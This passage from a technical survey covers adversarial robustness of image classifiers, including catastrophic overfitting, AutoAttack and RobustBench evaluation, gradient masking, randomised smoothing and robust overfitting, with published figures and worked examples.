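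FGSM makes the collapse possible because its full-sized step tests only one corner of the box of permitted changes. The network can lower its training loss by becoming robust throughout the box, but it can also do so by bending its loss surface until the slope at the starting point leads to a harmless corner. The attack then misses high losses elsewhere in the box. A 2025 thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, found traces of this bending before the collapse, in a few training examples for which the attack step lowered the loss instead of raising it.

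Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the event almost batch by batch. He trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and a budget of 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. A closer look at the decisive 100 batches, about a quarter of an epoch, gave these figures:

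| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Agreement between the directions of the training attack and PGD (cosine; 1 means identical) | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Throughout the collapse, the network remained robust to FGSM and its clean accuracy improved, so a developer who tracked only those two measures would have thought training was going well. A weak PGD test would also have missed the problem, because accuracy under three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was succeeding. This is gradient masking, though nobody had designed it into the defence. The only early sign was a decline in the agreement between the two attack directions, which began 200 to 300 batches before robustness started to fall.

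Training does not repair the damage because the training loss is nearly the same at the robust and collapsed weights, so minimizing it does little to move the weights back towards the robust ones. Pan compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights from earlier batches, which had stayed robust. Along a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its value.

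Other researchers describe the change by what the network has learned. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, a hidden response to a planted trigger, with the FGSM pattern acting as the trigger. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features* found that the network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. These accounts are compatible with Pan's, because he measured where the weights go, not which patterns they respond to.

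### Remedies and what they deliver

*SORA* (2026), which proposes its own fast training method, groups earlier remedies into those that add randomness to the attack, those that adapt its step size, and those that add a penalty to the loss. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty methods using the same network and training schedule, with no extra data. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results, with the mean and standard deviation of three runs for the AutoAttack suite.

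| Training method | Time in seconds | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6,954 | 85.35% | 44.33 ± 0.08% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 7,027 | 82.36% | 50.49 ± 0.15% |
| "Free" | 1,979 | 75.20% | 44.34 ± 0.17% |
| Plain FGSM | 1,996 | 69.17% | 37.28 ± 0.30% |
| FGSM with random start | 1,902 | 77.66% | 43.09 ± 5.33% |
| GradAlign | 5,612 | 79.39% | 47.99 ± 0.62% |
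| ELLE | 2,943 | 77.78% | 32.46 ± 25.27% |
| LIET | 2,605 | 80.68% | 49.99 ± 0.15% |

LIET, a single-step method that removes information about the label during training, comes within half a percentage point of the best PGD result in 37% of the training time. "Free" training falls six points short of PGD with weight averaging. It appears to match plain PGD, but the comparison with averaged weights is fairer because Pan and Yao describe weight averaging as part of their standard set-up.

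Plain FGSM scores 37% rather than zero because Pan and Yao keep the version of each network that did best under PGD on a separate set of images. In Pan's runs with the same set-up, the collapse came at epochs 19 to 21 out of 100, so the saved version has had about a fifth of the full training.

The remedies can be slow or unreliable. GradAlign penalises the network when the slopes at neighbouring points differ. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images, it took 35,944 seconds, compared with 28,575 for PGD. ELLE, which encourages a locally linear loss, has a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs, so at least one run must have scored far below the others. A developer who trains a network once and deploys it cannot tell from published averages whether that run was one of the poor ones.

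Pan's own remedy uses the running average of the weights. At the end of each epoch, the software measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 images kept out of training. If accuracy has dropped more than 8 points below its best value, it replaces the current weights with the average. On CIFAR-10, the underlying training method collapsed in two of four runs without this safeguard and in none of four with it. The protected networks averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as PGD training with averaged weights, and took 1.05 hours to train instead of about two.

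The reset must happen early, because the average also deteriorates once the weights have drifted for long enough. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.61%, while a threshold of 10 points, which triggered the reset one epoch later, led to 7.94%. The evidence for the safeguard is also limited. It intervened in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs, and Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The safeguard cannot rescue plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights.

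An accuracy loss of exactly zero under attack is more likely to come from a weak attack or masked gradients than from a network that the attack cannot harm. Pham, Ho and Doan (2025), in *Regularized Adversarial Training for Robust CNN Image Classification*, report that adversarial training with a penalty on large weights reduced the accuracy lost to PGD on CIFAR-10 from 65.93 percentage points to zero. Pan and Yao's training also includes such a penalty, but their plain PGD network lost 37 points under ten-step PGD.

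Even a sound test during training can miss a collapse in robustness. One of Pan's failed networks kept a high accuracy under ten-step PGD on the 1,000 monitoring images after it had lost its robustness on the test set. A network that will run unattended therefore needs a final test with stronger attacks, on images that were not used for training or for choosing which version to keep.

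## How robustness is measured and how much adversarial training gives

A robust accuracy of 50% means a particular attack failed on half of the test images. A better attack might succeed on some of those images, so the figure depends on the strength of the attack as well as on the network. Several published defences lost most of their reported robustness under more careful attacks.

### Upper and lower bounds

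Suppose a network misclassifies 10 of 100 test images without any attack, and an attack finds adversarial examples for another 40. These 50 failures are certain, since running the network on these images confirms the errors. A different attack might succeed on some of the remaining 50, so 50% is an upper bound on the network's accuracy under the worst permitted changes.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) point out in *RobustBench* that computing robustness exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Exact methods are therefore too slow for networks of useful size.

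Certification methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy. They try to prove that no permitted change can alter the label of a given image, and they count every image without a proof as a failure. This bound is often far below the upper bound from attacks, especially if the developer did not train the network for certification. The two bounds are close for one small five-layer network on the RobustBench leaderboard, which was built for verification. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 32.64% under attack, and proofs cover 32.24% of the images. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

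### How masked gradients inflate a score

A two-class network might give a picture of a truck a score of 2 for "truck" and 0 for "car". Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The slope of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, here 0.12, so PGD has a usable gradient.

Now the developer multiplies both scores by 100 before the softmax. The probability of "car" drops to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores zero. Every pixel's slope is then also zero, so PGD stays at its random starting point. Measured robust accuracy jumps, but the multiplication doesn't change which score is larger, so every adversarial example that fooled the original network still works. An attacker can find these examples by dividing the scores by 100.

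Rounding causes a similar problem. If software rounds each pixel to one of 16 levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Attackers get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They keep the rounding when they compute the network's output, but when they compute slopes they replace it with a smooth function, often one that passes its input through unchanged. If a defence adds random noise or crops the image at random, attackers average the slopes over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation.

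Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced BPDA in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly. Mądry's adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking.

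Two years later, papers proposing new defences commonly tested them against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, nevertheless found successful attacks on thirteen such defences. One defence deleted random pixels and reconstructed the image before classifying it. An attack that combined BPDA with averaging over the random deletions reduced the defence's accuracy to 15%.

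The researchers then tried to find out why the attack had not done better. They attacked the classifier without the reconstruction step and found it somewhat robust by itself, although its developers had trained it only on deleted and reconstructed images. A better attack on the whole defence was therefore unlikely to get much below 15%. Another version needed about one second to reconstruct each image, so they reused their best attack and skipped further experiments that would have required too much computation. A slow defence can thus look stronger partly because evaluators test it less.

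### The parts of AutoAttack

An adaptive attack takes an expert's time and differs from one defence to the next, which makes scores hard to compare. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, is a fixed suite that anyone can run without choosing a step size. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four attacks in their present form:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. It works like PGD but shortens its steps when the loss stops improving.
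- Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) as its loss, aimed at particular wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that turns the image into a chosen wrong class.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that alters random square regions and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients.

The DLR loss deals with the scaling trick described above. If z stands for the network's scores before softmax, its basic form is

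DLR = −(score of the correct class − highest score of any other class) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If a picture of a truck gets scores of 5 for "truck", 3 for "car" and 1 for "dog", the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives −200/400, which is also −0.5, so scaling up the scores no longer makes the slopes vanish.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images the network still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. An image counts as robust only if all four fail, which is stricter than averaging the network's accuracy under each attack. If one attack fools the network on 40 of 100 images and a second fools it on 20 different ones, its accuracy under the pair is 40%, while the average of the two separate accuracies is 70%.

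The instructions for Croce and colleagues' software include a demonstration on 50 CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary PGD attack left an adversarially trained network with 58% accuracy. The first Auto-PGD attack fooled the network on 19 of the 46 images it had classified correctly, which left 54% accuracy, and the second fooled it on one more, which left 52%. The same network scores 59.53% on the full test. Its lower score on the 50 images is due to chance, since the standard error is about seven percentage points with 50 images and about half a point with 10,000.

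Researchers still take shortcuts because the full suite is slow. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a quarter of the test images and three attacks, and reports scores about half a point higher than those on the leaderboard. This difference is harmless for comparisons within one paper, but it is as large as some gaps between leading models.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark that gives every attack the same number of passes through a network and measures how close it comes to the smallest change that fools the network. Nobody knows the true minimum, so AttackBench uses the best result from all the attacks tested. An attack with a perfect score could therefore still miss smaller changes that every other attack missed.

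### The rules of RobustBench

RobustBench ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with separate tables for different datasets and perturbation budgets. The attacker knows the whole model. Croce and colleagues run the test themselves because developers' figures are often too high. For example, one adversarially trained network had a reported accuracy of 58%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.42%. Another network on the leaderboard, published at ICLR 2020 as a defence, classifies 93.79% of clean images correctly but only 0.26% under attack.

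To keep a standard test meaningful, the rules exclude three kinds of classifier:

- those whose gradients with respect to the input are generally zero, for example because they round the input,
- those that behave randomly, so that the same image can receive different labels,
- those that solve an optimisation problem for every image before they answer.

Such features often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. The exclusion reflects what AutoAttack can test, so some excluded methods may still work. A manufacturer whose camera software adds random noise can't get a RobustBench score and needs an adaptive evaluation instead.

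AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of a network even when the network follows the rules. The software therefore gives a warning when something looks wrong, such as a black-box attack that succeeds where the white-box attacks failed. This happened with a network that used k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the strongest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its accuracy was 18.50% under standard AutoAttack, which runs Square Attack once, and fell to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times.

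Another flagged entry added a block based on differential equations to an existing robust network and scored 71.28%. Evaluators then computed adversarial examples on the original network and tested the new one on them, which reduced its accuracy to 64.20%. This is below the original network's 66.56%, so the extra block had not helped. RobustBench publishes the lowest accuracy that any credible attack has produced, next to the AutoAttack figure.

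### The scores in 2026

In an April 2026 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, the best CIFAR-10 network under the ℓ∞ norm has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. It is a WideResNet, a convolutional network with many filters per layer, from a study of how robustness grows with scale. The first entry for CIFAR-100, which has equally small photographs but 100 classes, has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. The ImageNet figures below come from a May 2026 copy of the list that Croce and colleagues publish with their software.

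| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinarily trained WideResNet | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | First entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | First entry | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinarily trained ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | First entry, a transformer | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best single convolutional network | 78.02% | 58.48% |

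The ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR budget, so the rows do not show that large photographs are easier to defend than CIFAR-100 images. Under attack, even the best CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about one in five of the images it first classified correctly.

It took several years to get this far. The next table follows some of the leading CIFAR-10 entries, all measured with present-day attacks.

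| Year | What the developers used | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Additional unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A larger network and additional photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and a still larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

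Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% for their network in 2017, less than two percentage points above the network's current score. Few other defences of that period have held up so well. Later gains came with more data and larger networks, which may not fit on a small sensor. The best result for an 18-layer ResNet is 58.50%, from a network trained with 100 million synthetic images.

The newest entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard date from 2024. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained a transformer, a network that compares all parts of an image with one another instead of sliding filters across it. In their own AutoAttack run, it reached 74.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. They report a gain of 3.9 points over the previous best on CIFAR-10, but the result is only 1.3 points above the leaderboard's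 current top entry, and it was not listed there in April 2026.

Their experiments also show how much robustness depends on the training data. A smaller transformer trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs alone had 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD. When nine-tenths of the training images were synthetic, its accuracy rose to 73.77%.

*VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinarily trained ones of the same architecture and found that the robust networks lost 4.8 to 7.8 points of clean accuracy. The first table shows a loss of only about one point for the best CIFAR-10 network, but it compares that network with a much smaller ordinary one.

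### MeanSparse, a case of overestimation

*MeanSparse* (2024) proposed adding an operator to networks that have already gone through adversarial training. Each filter in a network produces values called features, which vary around a mean. The operator replaces every feature value close to the mean with the mean itself. If a feature has a mean of 2.0 and the operator covers a distance of 0.1, all values from 1.9 to 2.1 become 2.0. An attack that shifts the feature from 1.95 to 2.05 therefore doesn't change the value passed to later layers.

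Inside that range the operator's slope is zero, so a gradient attack gets no information about what a larger shift would do. To account for this, the inventors designed an adaptive form of PGD that penalizes changes to the features that the operator blocks. On a small ResNet, this attack was more effective than ordinary PGD, but most of the apparent gain in robustness remained.

Evaluators later ran Auto-PGD with BPDA, which lets the slope pass through the operator as if it were not there. The gain disappeared.

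| Base network | Robust accuracy without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

All three networks did slightly worse with the operator than without it. AutoAttack had overestimated their accuracy by two to three points, enough to put MeanSparse at the top of the CIFAR-10 table when ranked by the AutoAttack column. The automatic warning had not been triggered. The error is small compared with the collapse of earlier defences because the underlying adversarial training was sound.

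Some papers also repeat old figures. *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, still reports 62.12% for a MeanSparse network on ImageNet, while Croce and colleagues list it at 58.92%.

### How to read application studies

Studies of particular sensors seldom get this kind of scrutiny. Many report that adversarial training restored nearly all of the accuracy lost to an attack. How far such a result can be relied on depends on which attack the researchers used, at what budget, and whether they recomputed it on the hardened network.

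In *Towards Robustifying Image Classifiers against the Perils of Adversarial Attacks*, Anastasiou, Karagiorgou and colleagues (2022) used inspection images from a Philips factory in the Netherlands, where a camera checks shaver parts and printed logos for defects. They trained a convolutional network, used it to compute adversarial examples with ten attack methods, and trained a second network on the original and altered images together. The second network recovered much of the accuracy lost to the attacks, and they recommend adversarial training as the best general-purpose remedy.

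But they had computed the test attacks on the first network, so for the second these were transfer attacks. A real attacker with access to the factory's server could compute new ones for the second network. Mądry and colleagues' transfer tests showed that examples made for their robust network itself do far more damage than transferred ones. The factory study did not measure this, so a plant operator can't learn from it how the hardened network would fare against someone who targets it directly.

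Its tests of image filters, such as JPEG compression, have the same weakness because the researchers applied the filters to finished adversarial examples, as Hummel and colleagues did with their rounding.

Even an ordinary network will look robust if the perturbation budget is very small. A very large budget can make a network look less robust than it is, because the altered image may no longer match its label. Anastasiou and colleagues describe one of their PGD images as noisy, with altered colours and destroyed resolution. When a person can't tell a good print from an interrupted one, the correct answer is unclear.

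Comparisons between attacks also need a common budget. Podder and Ghosh attacked an undefended network for handwritten digits with several methods and reported the image quality after each attack. From their quality figures one can calculate how much a pixel typically changed, as a root mean square on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Typical change per pixel |
|---|---|---|
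| FGSM | 10% | 0.08 |
| Basic iterative method | 2% | 0.07 |
| PGD | 1.4% | 0.21 |
| DeepFool | 1.0% | 0.74 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 97.7% | 0.21 |

DeepFool lowered accuracy the most, but it changed the pixels by three-quarters of the brightness range, which leaves the digits barely recognisable. FGSM and the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start, can be compared fairly because their changes were about equally large. Accuracy under the iterative method was a fifth of that under FGSM.

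The 97.7% accuracy under the Carlini and Wagner attack in the last row suggests that the attack was badly configured. The attack is one of the stronger known methods, and PGD had defeated the same network with changes of similar size. If the network had been a new defence and this had been the only test, a reader might have mistaken the figure for evidence of robustness.

A reader who has the network and the test images can also run the attack with a budget of half the brightness range, which is enough to turn any image uniform gray. If accuracy stays above chance, the attack isn't working.

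### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a lower bound on robustness that no later attack can overturn. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method builds a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. To label an image x, g adds random noise to many copies of x, runs f on each and returns the most frequent answer. The noise added to each input value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

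Suppose f answers "truck" for a share p of the noisy copies, and p is above one half. Then g also answers "truck" for every altered image x′ that satisfies

‖x′ − x‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹(0.9), for example, is 1.28. An attacker who moves the image by a distance d moves the cloud of noisy copies by d. If d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the share of "truck" answers can't change much. In the worst case, the decision boundary of f is a flat surface at right angles to the move, and the share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). The share stays above one half as long as d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

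With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed ℓ₂ distance is 0.32. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so if the attacker changes all of them by the same amount, the guarantee covers only 0.32/√3,072 per value, or about 1.5 brightness steps out of 255. Covering the leaderboard's budget of 8 steps would require a distance of 1.74. A larger σ extends the guarantee but also makes the noisy copies harder to classify, which lowers p.

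In practice, p has to be estimated from samples, so the proof holds with high probability, not certainty. If the network classifies all of 100,000 noisy copies as "truck", then p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the guaranteed distance is about 3.8σ. The computation is heavy for a battery-powered device because even an uncertified answer from g requires running the network many times per picture.

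Certified accuracy is the share of test images that g labels correctly and whose label is guaranteed not to change within the stated distance. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used an image-generating network to remove most of the noise before classification, and reached 71% on ImageNet for an ℓ₂ distance of 0.5. This figure is not directly comparable with the 59.68% at the top of the ImageNet leaderboard, which allows much larger changes to the image. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, a distance of 0.5 changes each value by a third of one brightness step, while the leaderboard allows four steps per value.

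Adversarial training can also improve the base classifier used in randomized smoothing, and related methods provide proofs of robustness to adversarial patches. Each proof covers only the input changes its threat model allows.

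## Why the robustness stays partial

The best CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under attack, although its developers trained it against perturbations up to the same limit of 8/255. A conflict between robustness and accuracy on unaltered images may be part of the cause. The training set may also be too small, long training can reduce robustness on new images, and some attacked images no longer show the object named in their label.

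### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task that no classifier can solve both accurately and robustly. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one reliable feature and d weak ones:

- x₁ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of the other d features is a random number from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

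Let p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. An attacker with a budget of ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label. The average then centres on −0.03y, and its sign is wrong 99.9% of the time. The same budget barely changes x₁, which is either +1 or −1.

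A classifier could combine x₁ with the weak features, but Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the attacker's budget is at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ δp / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and a clean accuracy of 99%, δ is 0.01 and the limit is 19%. In unaltered data, x₁ is wrong in 5% of inputs. The classifier can make mistakes on at most 1% of all inputs, so it can follow x₁ in at most a fifth of those inputs. Under attack, the weak features contradict x₁ in the 95% of inputs where x₁ is right. These attacked inputs look exactly like the unaltered ones in which x₁ is wrong, so the classifier again follows x₁, and is therefore correct, in at most a fifth of them, or 19% of all inputs.

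A classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Giving up four points of clean accuracy therefore raises the limit on accuracy under attack from 19% to 95%.

More data can't remove this conflict, because the limit applies even to a developer who knows the distributions exactly. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar result for another kind of artificial data, where adversarial training causes a fixed loss of clean accuracy in all but a special case, even with unlimited data. Both results concern particular distributions, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly states only that distributions with this conflict exist.

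Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks on real images. With few training images, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. With the full training sets it reduced clean accuracy, so a shortage of data does not obviously explain that loss.

### Distances between classes in real image sets

In the task above, the two classes overlap, since any combination of feature values can occur with either label. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether classes in common image datasets also overlap. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distances in brightness steps out of 255, excluding a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet covers a subset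 of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Budget ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 steps | 188 steps | 207 steps |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 54 steps | 56 steps |
| SVHN | 8 steps | 24 steps | 28 steps |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 steps | 46 steps | 57 steps |

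All the distances are more than twice the budget. If this also holds for every possible image, a classifier that assigns each input to the class containing the nearest possible image would be perfectly accurate and robust. On CIFAR-10, an attack that changes an image by 8 steps leaves it within 8 steps of its own class and at least 46 steps from any other. Yang and colleagues concluded that the conflict comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the task.

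The proof doesn't show how to train such a classifier, which would need to know every possible image of every class. A developer has only 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and a new picture of a dog usually differs from every stored dog by far more than 8 steps at some pixel, so its distances to the stored pictures may not reveal its class. The limit of Tsipras and colleagues still holds where classes overlap. The measurements make it an unlikely explanation for low robustness on these four datasets, but they don't show how much data or what kind of network a robust classifier needs.

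Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets, not the full distributions behind them, and warn that curated benchmarks may give a false sense of security. Benchmark pictures usually show one clear object, but in images from the camera beside the track, a distant truck and a distant van may each cover only a few grey pixels. The gap between the two classes could therefore be much smaller than in the benchmarks.

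Training results suggest that the networks failed to generalise. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 93% of its training images correctly under ten-step PGD, but only 44% of the test images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, helped in some cases. It raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% with TRADES at β = 6 and left clean accuracy about the same, but it slightly lowered robust accuracy, from 43.5% to 43.1%, with standard adversarial training.

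Researchers still disagree about the conflict between robustness and accuracy. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) questions whether it is intrinsic and cites Nakkiran's proposal that the networks are too simple to be both robust and accurate. That explanation would fit the failure of Mądry's small networks under PGD training. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

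Developers can also reduce the loss of clean accuracy by combining networks. MixedNUTS, an entry on RobustBench, mixes the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one. It has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.25% and 70.69% for a single network of the same type as its robust one. The combination gains about two points of clean accuracy and loses about one point of robust accuracy, but the device has to run two large networks on every image.

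### How many examples robustness needs

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied artificial data on which standard and robust accuracy can both be high if there are enough training examples. Each input is a vector of d values drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ for label +1 and −θ for label −1, and with standard deviation σ in every value.

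Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 5. A learner takes one labelled example, multiplies x by its label, and uses the result as the weights w of a linear classifier. For a new input with label +1, the score w·x is about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600. The classifier predicts +1 when the score is positive, so it is right more than 99.9% of the time after training on one example.

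The best attack on a linear classifier lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. Each weight consists of a signal of size 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 5, so its average absolute size is about 4.1, and ‖w‖₁ is about 41,000 for 10,000 weights. With ε = 0.5, the attack lowers the margin by about 20,000 and almost always succeeds. If the learner instead averages 100 examples, the noise in each weight shrinks to 0.5 and ‖w‖₁ falls to about 10,000. The same attack then removes only half the margin, so the classifier withstands it. The noise in the weights mostly cancels when the classifier adds up thousands of values from a clean input, but an attacker can exploit all of it.

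Schmidt and colleagues proved that the extra examples are necessary in general. They let σ grow in proportion to the fourth root of d, so that one example is always enough for 99% clean accuracy. The number n needed for robustness then satisfies

c · ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ · ε²√d

where c and c′ are fixed constants. The lower limit applies to every learning algorithm, including neural networks, and with fewer examples the expected robust accuracy is hardly better than 50%, which constant guessing would also achieve. A hundred times as many input values requires roughly ten times as many examples. The pixels of a photograph are not independent in this way, so the formula can't tell a developer how many photographs CIFAR-10 would need.

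In a second data model, where every value is either +1 or −1, robust accuracy needs no more training examples than clean accuracy, because the classifier can undo the attack by rounding each value back to +1 or −1, much as it can on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network of Schmidt and colleagues fitted its training images almost perfectly under attack but classified only 47% of test images correctly under attack.

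Later work supports this emphasis on data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) says the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), theoretical guarantees for robust generalisation must depend on the number of input values unless the data have additional structure.

### Robust overfitting

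In ordinary deep learning, developers often train for as long as they can, because accuracy on new images usually keeps improving or levels off. In adversarial training, long runs can do harm. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD and tracked its robust accuracy after every epoch. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the training schedule first reduced the step size for the weights. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, while the network was still becoming more robust on its training images. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets they tested:

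| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Highest robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping: keeping the version of the network that was most robust on images held out from training. With early stopping, standard PGD training performed as well as TRADES, whose published result also depended on stopping early. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Much of the apparent progress since Mądry's method therefore came from the choice of epoch. The peaks in the table are slightly too high because Rice and colleagues picked them using the test images.

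Early stopping alone did at least as well as penalties on large weights, smoother schedules for the step size, hiding part of each training image, or blending pairs of training images. Adding unlabelled images could do better, but the results varied widely from one epoch to the next.

Robust overfitting is worse with larger perturbation budgets. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, it was much weaker at 2/255 than at 8/255. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* offers the same explanation for robust overfitting, catastrophic overfitting and the overfitting of ordinary networks: the network suddenly becomes highly confident about certain training images, apparently because it has memorised them.

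Another remedy is adversarial weight perturbation, published in 2020. Before each update, the software shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours weights that still work well after small changes. On RobustBench, a network trained this way on the CIFAR-10 photographs alone has 56.17% robust accuracy, compared with 53.08% for a TRADES network of the same architecture. Among networks trained with additional photographs, the scores are 60.04% and 59.53%. The smaller gain is consistent with weight perturbation partly making up for missing data, though the networks may also differ in other ways.

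*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure and considers early stopping and weight averaging only partial solutions. It also notes that using a small network instead of a large one reduces robust accuracy much more than clean accuracy. One response is distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large robust one. This is attractive for battery-powered sensors because the large network is needed only during training.

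### Images from diffusion models

Because photographs are expensive to collect and label, developers now generate images with diffusion models, which are networks that turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. A developer can train a diffusion model on the CIFAR-10 photographs, have it produce millions of new pictures of each class, and use these for adversarial training.

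With enough generated images, robust overfitting almost disappears. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) compared 400-epoch runs with and without 20 million generated images. Robustness peaked at about epoch 87 without them, but at the end of training with them, and early stopping then made little difference. This is good evidence that a lack of data causes much of the overfitting, although a generator trained on 50,000 photographs can't supply all the variety that new photographs would.

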